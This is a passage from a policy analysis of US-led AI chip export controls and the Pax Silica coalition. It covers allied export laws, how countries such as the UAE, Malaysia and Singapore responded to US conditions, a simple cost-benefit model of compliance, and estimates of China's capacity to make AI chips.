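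The definitions in the declaration are broad. A summary from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), lists software, materials and know-how as sensitive technology, along with the parts and raw materials needed to make them. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The signatories could therefore cooperate on almost anything that goes into a data centre.

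The declaration's duties are much narrower than its definitions. The ten governments proposed working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that it leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments. No reported provision would oblige Japan, for example, to refuse an export it wanted to allow. The technology security working group is the most likely place for members to agree on common controls later.

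Some of the practical work would depend on American money. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, although Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available. The system would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to find suspicious shipments, and would speed up cargo from trusted shippers. The group could use it to detect diversion. Whoever runs the system would also have some influence over which companies count as trusted, though customs decisions would still depend on national law.

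Science and Technology Daily, the Chinese government's science policy newspaper, accused the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration of building an "exclusive small circle". Its article *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) argued that a few countries could not define AI governance for everyone. "Exclusive" is accurate for China but less so for other countries, since Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months. The EU did not sign in San Francisco, but 金融界 expected the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within the week.

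Signing did not protect members from American controls. The US government announced a new licence requirement for chips going to Singapore on 16 November, the day after Singapore signed. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the details and discussing the rule's scope with American officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but could help US officials check how companies use the chips, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had also signed, and they too belong to a group of countries for which exporters need a US licence. Three of the ten signatories are therefore both partners in protecting the supply chain and destinations that US officials consider risky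 for chips.

### What allies can refuse under their own laws

The allied governments have real power over the supply chain, but it comes from their national export laws and not from Pax Silica.

| Government | What it can withhold | Main legal basis | Main cost of following the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | EU export regulation and a national list | China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 |
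| Japan | Equipment for coating, etching and cleaning wafers; some lithography; specialised chemicals | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | China provided over 40 per cent of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2024 |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory and the know-how for making it | Foreign Trade Act and a law protecting core industrial technology | Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China |
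| Taiwan | Finished AI processors | Foreign Trade Act and a list of strategic goods | TSMC lost Huawei, about 14 per cent of its revenue in 2019 |
| Germany | Zeiss mirrors and Trumpf lasers for ASML's most advanced machines | EU export regulation and the Foreign Trade and Payments Act | Fewer orders through ASML, and a risk of Chinese retaliation against German industry |

The Dutch government has used its power over exports the most, usually after American pressure. In 2018 it gave ASML a licence to send an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. US officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch government let the licence lapse. ASML has never delivered one of these machines to a Chinese customer.

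ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines caused a longer argument. They can also produce fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes each layer several times. When the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, it had no agreement with the Netherlands or Japan, so Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken some of the sales American companies lost. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its text. The Japanese licence requirements took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September.

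These controls were similar to the American ones but differed in some ways. Japan's rule formally covers exports to most of the world and does not name China. Neither government adopted the US restriction on citizens helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The first Dutch list also left out two older ASML models that US officials wanted to keep from China's most advanced factories. In October 2023 the United States therefore claimed control over shipments of those models to such factories if the machines contained any American parts.

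In September 2024 the Dutch government put the same two models on its own list, so ASML could apply for a licence to The Hague instead of Washington. The government had regained the power to decide on licences, but only by adopting a control that the United States had already imposed. It still had some room to disagree about individual sales and about repairs to machines in China, and Prime Minister Dick Schoof had said that August that it would take ASML's economic interests into account.

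When the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted equipment shipped from countries whose export controls it trusted, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and about 30 others. It did not exempt equipment from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. An exempt government decides for itself whether to allow a sale, but it knows the United States could withdraw the exemption if it allows too many.

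South Korea has less room to refuse because Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China and need American permission to keep bringing in the equipment those factories run on. The United States used to give them open-ended permission, but it announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw this and later replaced it with one-year approvals. A dispute over high-bandwidth memory could therefore put those factories at risk as well.

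Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, which limits its options even more. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with the American foreign direct product rule, not a Taiwanese law. In June 2025 the Taiwanese government added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of companies that Taiwanese exporters need a licence to supply. By then American rules largely determined whether the two companies could buy advanced chips from Taiwan, but the Taiwanese listing also covers goods outside US jurisdiction.

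Germany could, in theory, stop production of the most advanced lithography machines, because only the German company Zeiss makes mirrors precise enough for them. Such an extreme step would hurt ASML, TSMC and the United States before it hurt China. In practice, Germany's influence comes from smaller decisions, such as whether Zeiss may send spare parts to Chinese factories. US officials were pressing Germany on this in 2024.

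Besides losing sales, allied countries risk Chinese retaliation. In 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its export controls, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, citing bad management and the risk of losing technology. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers ran short of basic chips within weeks. Court documents showed that US officials had told the Dutch government that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave if the company wanted to avoid American restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

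### The MATCH Act

A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would make it harder for allies to keep their own version of the controls. It would give allied governments a deadline to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own restrictions to their companies' machines through its rules on foreign-made products. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

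The bill responds to a reasonable complaint from American toolmakers. If the United States forbids a sale and Japan allows a similar one, the Chinese factory still gets its machine and only the American company loses. But Japan and the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of a stricter common rule, since their toolmakers earn so much in China. In June, Dutch officials and companies were already worried about how further restrictions would affect ASML.

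The bill could influence allies without passing. A Dutch minister who expects the United States to act alone has a reason to agree to milder controls first, because the Netherlands would then keep control of the licences. The Dutch could still negotiate, and might well get concessions on repairs or older machines, but the United States would have roughly decided the outcome beforehand.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

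On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Unlike controls on chips, this action did not depend on any ally's machines or factories.

The government had just presented its policy on new models as voluntary. An executive order issued in June called for a framework that would let officials examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

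Users abroad lost access to the withdrawn models whether or not their governments had signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Chips already installed abroad would have kept working, but Anthropic held the weights of these models. A British or Japanese firm with a service built on one of them had to switch to an older model or a competitor's, and any tests of the original would no longer show how the service behaved.

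G7 leaders met at Évian, France, within days of the withdrawal. The other six governments could raise the matter with the United States directly, but none had the legal power to make Anthropic restore models that the US government had forbidden it to provide. The withdrawal continued for about two weeks after the summit.

The episode did not deter governments from joining Pax Silica either. The EU, Germany and Greece signed the declaration on 23 June, and eight more countries signed on 26 June, while the models were unavailable. Helberg was promoting a shared international commitment on the future of AI at the time (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). The new signatories presumably valued access to chips and investment enough to accept some uncertainty about models. They may also have thought they had a better chance of influencing the United States from inside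 the group.

The US government could argue that it had to act quickly, because officials who think a model is dangerous cannot wait for 25 governments to agree, and a foreign customer could do as much damage with it in a week as an American one. That is a good reason to let one government impose a short emergency suspension, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone how long the suspension lasts, since 19 days would have been enough to consult the countries affected.

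### Joint rules or American policy?

Joint rule-making requires at least that other governments can change a rule before it takes effect, and that the leading state cannot drop it at will. The controls on chipmaking machines partly meet that description. The Dutch and Japanese governments negotiated for months, chose their own lists and left out restrictions they did not want. They still issue the licences. The United States needed their consent because its own toolmakers could not replace ASML and many Japanese machines can be built without American parts.

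For chips and models, by contrast, the United States seems to decide alone. BIS issued the Diffusion Rule and later abandoned it without needing any ally's agreement. In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell some powerful chips to China. That was hard on companies in the Netherlands and Japan, which had given up sales of machines so that China could not make such chips itself. The Dutch and Japanese governments had no vote on that change or on the withdrawal of Anthropic's models.

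Allies could probably demand more than they do. The Dutch and German governments together could stop production of the most advanced lithography machines, and the EU is a large market for American chips and cloud services. Newswav cites an EU-US agreement under which the EU is to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. But *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that the lack of a common European chip policy weakens Europe's bargaining power, and that a divided Europe is easier for the United States to manage. Withholding machines would also immediately hurt the companies that make them, so allied governments have used their power to soften American proposals more often than to make their own.

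The Netherlands and Japan are therefore more than followers, though the word roughly fits most of the other members. The United States decides who may buy AI chips and use American models, while a few allies have a real say over the machines that make the chips. None of them makes these decisions through Pax Silica. That could change if the working group on technology security drew up common rules and the United States agreed not to alter them alone. A smaller step would be to promise members notice and a hearing before imposing a new licence requirement on them. Singapore would then have had a chance to respond to the rule as well as study it.

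## Do governments change their own rules to keep access?

Malaysia began requiring its own permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia gave assurances mainly through contracts and company promises, and Singapore prosecuted suspected fraud under laws it already had. All four wanted to keep buying American chips, but they also had other reasons for some of these steps.

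### When compliance is worth it

A government that wants access has a reason to accept the conditions when

V − C > A

V is the value to the country of having access, C is the cost of meeting the conditions, and A is the value of the country's best alternative, such as buying Chinese chips.

Suppose Arvania, the hypothetical country that wanted 20,000 chips, values five years of access to American chips at $10 billion. To keep that access, its data centres would have to give up Chinese tenants worth $2.5 billion and spend $0.5 billion on checks. These conditions cost $3 billion, so complying is worth a net $7 billion. If Arvania's best alternative is worth $4 billion, it complies. It would refuse if the alternative were worth more than $7 billion.

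| Value of the alternative | Access minus conditions | Does Arvania comply? | Highest cost it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $7 billion | Yes | $6 billion |
| $6 billion | $7 billion | Yes | $4 billion |
| $8 billion | $7 billion | No | $2 billion |

Arvania would accept conditions that cost it at most V − A in total. When the alternative is worth $6 billion, that limit is $4 billion, and the security conditions already use $3 billion of it. If a safety standard cost Arvania more than another $1 billion, it would choose the alternative.

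Arvania might also spend the $3 billion to meet the conditions, still not get the chips, and have to fall back on its alternative. Complying is worthwhile only if the chance of getting access is greater than C ÷ (V − A). This threshold is 50 per cent when the alternative is worth $4 billion, and 75 per cent when it is worth $6 billion. Vague conditions make access less certain, so they discourage compliance even when the penalty is large.

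### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus studied a similar problem in *Climate Clubs* (2015). A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the full cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries, so each country does better by staying out of an agreement and letting others pay. Nordhaus proposed a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

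Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions at four carbon prices, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no coalition lasted unless it required almost nothing of its members. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 per cent brought in every region. At $50, the coalition needed a tariff of about 5 per cent to come close to full success, and at $100 even the highest tariffs achieved little more than countries would have achieved on their own.

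In the inequality, the tariff lowers A and the carbon price raises C. Small penalties can therefore sustain a modest standard, but a demanding one can fail even with large penalties. The comparison overstates the strength of a chip coalition in one respect. Small tariffs leave the countries that impose them slightly better off, so they have a reason to carry out the threat, whereas a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale.

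### The Gulf agreements

In 2023 the United States began to require licences for sales of Nvidia's best chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. That December the head of G42, the leading Emirati AI company, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work closely with both the United States and China. G42's investment arm soon sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The agreement was backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments, and it reportedly required G42 to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

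The condition very probably caused this change. G42 had chosen its Chinese suppliers freely, it dropped them within months of the licence requirement, and its chief executive cited American partners as the reason. But the duty was in a company's contract, not in Emirati law, and the country's telephone networks kept using Huawei equipment. The United States had also wanted those networks changed when the UAE was negotiating to buy F-35 fighter jets. The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021, and an official cited limits on its sovereignty and a cost-benefit analysis. Replacing equipment in one company's data centres cost the country much less than rebuilding a national network would have.

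The terms expanded when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The two governments announced a data centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations further into line with US rules and to prevent diversion. It also agreed to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.

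Saudi Arabia made a similar deal. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, reportedly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. In November 2025, during a visit by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the two governments signed an AI partnership and Saudi Arabia raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The next day the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, if they met security and reporting requirements. Each company could buy more computing power than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all of a country's ordinary buyers combined over three years.

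The investment terms are harder to attribute to the desire for chips. Both countries' state funds were already large investors in the United States, and governments tend to include existing plans in the totals they announce. An investment pledge also isn't an AI standard, because it doesn't affect how anyone builds or uses a model. It looks more like payment for access, and few other countries could afford it.

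### Malaysia's permits

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a permit and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The ministry made this legal change without a new vote in parliament, using a clause of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on Malaysia's own control list.

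Ten days earlier Bloomberg had reported that the United States was drafting a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. The timing suggests that the threat of restrictions prompted the permit requirement, or at least hastened it. But on 7 July Trump had also threatened a 25 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods, which gave Malaysia another reason to please Washington. In October it signed a trade agreement promising to align with US export controls. That promise was part of a bargain over tariffs, and nobody outside the negotiations can say how much the desire for chips influenced it.

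The permits did not keep Malaysia off the American list of November 2026. Two days after the new rule appeared, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centres to comply with it. But he said Malaysia had received no evidence that their tenants had illegally re-exported chips, and that it could not "simply accuse", according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The next day a deputy minister promised to review chip shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

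On 23 November the United States added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six related firms to the Entity List. American officials suspected that Nvidia chips were being diverted through them to China, which Megaspeed denies. Malaysia then told its 117 approved data centre projects not to do business with the seven firms. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) describes this both as a request and as an order, so its legal force is unclear. The US blacklist is much more clearly the cause, since Malaysia repeated it within days.

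A government that changes its rules may still struggle to enforce them. On 1 December Johari asked how Malaysia could enforce the controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and said it had asked the United States for a list. The 2025 permits help little with this because they cover only chips leaving the country. The Financial Action Task Force also changed laws more than it changed practice.

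The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said it would not agree to stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The November rule instead controls advanced chips going into Malaysian data centres, and it does not prevent a Chinese company from building a factory. Anwar may have been describing a separate demand in the trade talks, or may have misunderstood the rule. In either case, he rejected a condition that is not in the rule and left the restriction on Chinese tenants largely unchallenged.

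Anwar also said that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. In the model's terms, he thought the alternative was worth little. Malaysia stands to lose more than access to AI chips, because it sells the United States large amounts of ordinary semiconductors.

### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore has been more willing to investigate than to change its rules. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and the cases involved about $390 million. Lying to a supplier is a crime under Singapore's own law, so prosecutors could act without enforcing US export controls. Police and customs also opened an investigation that month into several companies, including Megaspeed.

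According to Tham, Singapore let US officials inspect goods and documents at Megaspeed in June 2025. After the rule of November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further, saying the two governments were working out a mechanism for the United States to do its own enforcement. The journalist Wong Pei Ting (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that Singapore had asked for information about where Megaspeed's chips went, but the prime minister said it had not received all of it. Malaysia made a similar complaint a week later. Both governments say they want to prevent diversion, but they lack customer records that American officials and companies are more likely to have.

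Singapore gives up fairly little by cooperating. It accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only about 1 per cent of the chips are used there, and most of the rest never enter the country. Its reputation as an honest place to do business matters far more, and the government would probably have prosecuted a large fraud without American pressure. But false statements about the destination of servers would have attracted less attention if nobody had restricted the chips. It is unclear from the evidence how much of Singapore's effort was due to the United States.

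In return, Singapore wants "trusted access" for legitimate companies. Its ministries used the phrase in their first statement on the rule, reproduced in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). On 17 November, the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements, which committed them to further talks but did not grant an exemption.

### First responses in Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

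The November rule gives governments a reason to improve their own export controls even if no official threatens them. When BIS considers a licence for one of the five listed countries, it will weigh how effective that country's controls are and how well it coordinates enforcement with BIS, according to webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026). BIS could therefore refuse a licence to a careful company in Jakarta because Indonesia's customs service is weak, which gives the company a reason to lobby for a stronger one.

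Indonesia responded to the US export controls on 27 November with three measures: a single national position, better governance of digital infrastructure, and talks with the United States. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) also reports that Communications Minister Meutya Hafid urged data centres to know who their customers are and what they use the computers for. Checking what customers use the computers for closely fits the American rule, whose exception for recommender systems depends on what a tenant is running. But Hafid's statement was not a regulation, and it included no penalty for operators that ignore it.

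Thailand's investment board announced no change. Its head, Narit Therdsteerasukdi, said on 18 November that the rule was unlikely to affect Thailand because its main digital investors, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, are American. bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026) adds that Narit welcomed the extra reporting as good for transparency and noted that Thailand's regional competitors face the same terms. The equal treatment matters because a condition hurts a country less if companies can't avoid it by moving to a neighbouring country.

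Narit may have been too confident about the cost. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of capacity in Southeast Asia's data centre boom at about 32 to 63 per cent, so C could be twice as large at the high end as at the low end. The cost also differs between countries, because one that hosts mostly American cloud companies has far less to lose than one that built for Chinese tenants.

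Brazil's government began by assessing the rule's impact, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported the day after the announcement. The rule could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and private data centres encouraged by Redata, a tax scheme, according to Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the lack of any explanation in the rule for Brazil's place on the list. It suggests the most likely reason is a data centre project at the port of Pecém, which is to be used by TikTok, founded by the Chinese company ByteDance. If Brazilian officials aren't told the reason, they can hardly know which change would get Brazil removed from the list.

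Brazil has also refused a US demand. In 2025 Trump imposed extra tariffs that brought the rate on many Brazilian goods to 50 per cent, and demanded an end to the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro anyway. The independence of its courts matters much more to a country than customer checks at data centres, so this refusal is weak evidence of whether Brazil would accept the checks.

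### India

India is a poor test of whether governments change their rules to keep access, because the United States has rarely made India's access to AI chips depend on a particular reform. The Diffusion Rule's quota for India never took effect, and India is not one of the five countries listed in November 2026.

India has still moved closer to the United States. In a joint statement on trade in February 2026, the two governments said they would greatly increase trade in technology products, including the processors used in data centres. In November India signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose signatories want to draw up a joint list of technologies that need more protection, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative*. India might eventually change its export controls to match such a list. So far it has only signed a political statement, and it had many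 other reasons to sign, including its rivalry with China and its wish to attract chip factories.

### The American AI exports programme

The United States also tries to raise the value of access. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers full packages of American AI technology. Each package includes chips, servers and cloud services, data preparation systems, AI models, cybersecurity, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. A hospital system abroad could buy everything from one group instead of finding a supplier for each part. The companies choose the target countries and can ask the US government for loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but they must still obey US export controls.

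Officials added more at the AI summit in India in February 2026. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes three additions. One would combine leading AI companies from partner countries with the American package. Another provides financing through bodies such as the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank. The third is a technology corps to help governments use AI in public services. It sits within the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad.

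If this support were worth $2 billion to Arvania, complying would be worth $9 billion (10 + 2 − 3), so it would comply even if the alternative were worth $8 billion. The programme could also make the alternative less attractive over time, because switching to a Chinese supplier becomes expensive once a health ministry has trained its staff and built its records around American software.

Scott and Pan find that allies remain sceptical of American intentions and fear a "kill switch" that Washington could use to force a diplomatic agreement. Scott and Pan recommend that the United States include allied companies' products more fully in its offer and help partners plan for interruptions. A buyer that fears losing everything in a dispute will value access less than it would if supply were guaranteed.

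The same officials now offer American AI and control access to it. According to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026), Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, told reporters on 1 December that only trusted partners would keep access to American technology. He also said the United States looked forward to exporting its AI packages securely to Indonesia and its neighbours. In these remarks, he did not say what a country must do to be trusted.

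### Which changes did the conditions cause?

| Country | US condition | Domestic response | Form | Did the condition cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Licence requirement, 2023 | G42 dropped Chinese suppliers, 2023–2024 | Contract | Very probably |
| UAE | Chip agreement, May 2025 | Promise to align security rules, and investment | Intergovernmental promise | The promise probably; much of the investment is uncertain |
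| Saudi Arabia | Licence requirement, 2023 | Humain's promise not to buy Huawei equipment, 2025 | Company promise | Probably |
| Malaysia | Draft rule reported in July 2025 | Permits for exports of US AI chips, July 2025 | Law, under an existing statute | Probably, but tariffs also mattered |
| Malaysia | Blacklisting of Megaspeed, November 2026 | Data centres told to avoid the listed firms | Instruction of unclear legal force | Yes |
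| Singapore | US chip controls since 2022 | Fraud charges and customs inquiries, 2025 | Prosecutions under existing law | Cannot tell |
| Singapore | November 2026 rule | Work on a mechanism for US enforcement | Statement | Probably hastened by the rule |
| Indonesia | November 2026 rule | Data centres urged to check customers and uses | Statement | Yes, in timing |
| Thailand | November 2026 rule | No change announced by the investment board | Statement | No change to explain |
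| Brazil | November 2026 rule | Assessment of the impact | Statement | The assessment, yes |
| India | No specific reform demanded | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Political declaration | Cannot tell |

The conditions have changed what some companies and officials do, but they have produced little new law. Governments may prefer contracts and statements because these are quick to make and easy to reverse if Washington changes its policy again. The responses to the November rule are also only a few weeks old, which is too little time for any country to pass a major law.

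### Has any country adopted a safety standard to get chips?

None of these countries changed its own rules to keep access. The promises and permits cover who receives chips, who uses them and whose equipment is installed alongside them, because the United States asked about those things.

G42 is the closest example. Its 2024 agreement with Microsoft covered "responsible" development of AI as well as security. A month later, at a summit in Seoul, G42 and other companies promised to assess the severe risks of their most advanced models, and in February 2025 G42 published a policy for doing so. But these were company commitments, not government rules, and many of the other signatories had no trouble buying chips. G42 may have wanted to reassure Washington or to be seen among the leading developers.

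Some countries are writing safety rules for their own reasons. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with duties for high-risk AI in December 2024, a month before the Diffusion Rule and almost two years before the United States put Brazil on its list. Indonesia's communications ministry had drafted presidential regulations on AI ethics and a national AI plan by June 2026. *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reports that American technology companies were putting pressure on the government at the time.

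If anything, the US government's offers favour lighter rules. Scott and Pan report that the US AI partnership with India focuses on "pro-innovation regulation". A country hoping for a similar partnership has little reason to think strict model testing would help it get one.

Many buyers might nevertheless find a safety standard easy to accept. Few companies outside the United States and China train models near the frontier, so a law requiring tests before release would burden almost nobody in Thailand or Malaysia. It would be a greater burden for the UAE, which develops large models of its own. Host countries would also have much more to lose if the law covered foreign tenants of their data centers, who could move their training runs to a country that did not require tests.

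## Can a country escape the conditions by building or buying elsewhere?

A country that rejects the conditions can try to make its own AI chips, buy them from a supplier outside the coalition, or download a model that needs no licence. China matters most because it is the only non-member that makes AI chips in large numbers and because its companies publish many of the best downloadable models. As these alternatives improve, A rises in the inequality V − C > A, and countries have less reason to accept the coalition's terms.

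### How many chips can China make?

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Its main chip, the Ascend 950, does about a seventh as much arithmetic as Nvidia's B300, so Huawei would supply an estimated twenty-fifth as much computing power in total, the equivalent of roughly 880,000 Nvidia H100s against 23 million. Even the estimate most favourable to Huawei puts its total at only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

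High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the US controls of December 2024 took effect, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
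| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. On optimistic assumptions about new memory factories, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

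Other analysts mostly agree about the size of the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also concludes that Huawei is falling further behind. TrendForce reports that the Council puts Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even on assumptions that favour Huawei. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, calculating that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, also needs memory, and Epoch AI bases its memory forecasts on SemiAnalysis' own figures.

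A better objection is that arithmetic is the wrong measure for some work. Running a finished model depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. By that measure, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for the best Ascend 950 and $40,000 for a B300, a buyer gets about the same memory speed per dollar from either company. Training on Ascend chips is harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

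Huawei announced in the autumn that its AI chips outsell Nvidia's in China, as HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) reports. This is compatible with the estimates above, because US controls have kept most of Nvidia's best chips out of the Chinese market. Huawei also acknowledged that it cannot meet demand at home and plans few exports, but The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes it as exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

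Suppose Arvania's 20,000 chips are H100s and it wants the same computing power from Huawei. That would take about 2.3 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output, which China could spare for a country it wanted to win over. But if Huawei exported a tenth of its output, four such orders would use up nearly all of those exports. Chinese chips are therefore a plausible alternative for a few favoured countries but not for all of Southeast Asia or Latin America at once. A buyer would also take a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could break US export law, because the chips were probably designed or made with controlled US technology.

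### American chips by other routes

Chinese companies also get American chips that the controls were supposed to keep from them. Estimates of how many vary widely, because everyone involved has a reason to hide the trade. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the middle figure is large compared with Huawei's production, because most smuggled Nvidia chips are better than Huawei's.

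Outsiders seem to know little more about renting, since estimates of China-linked capacity in Southeast Asia vary widely. Until November 2026 the rentals were mostly legal. Large ones now need the new remote-access licence, but it is too early to know how many tenants will leave or hide who they are.

Diversion and rental weaken the controls but do not create a rival supplier. A smuggled chip still comes from Nvidia and TSMC, and its owner cannot count on spare parts, support or the next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* forecasts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Because of that preference, the coalition keeps some leverage even over companies evading its rules.

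### Models that anyone can download

The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones, a much smaller gap than the one in chip production. This is partly because Chinese developers have bought, rented or smuggled American chips, and partly because they have learned to do more with fewer chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese companies have since shared openly. It also finds that Chinese chip production grew faster as US controls tightened. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls probably sped up this effort more than they caused it.

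Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. The Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and considers it a rival to the top US models at coding (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). At four bits each, the model's roughly 3 trillion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on three standard servers with eight H100s each. Three servers could handle the work of a university or a small ministry, but not of a whole country.

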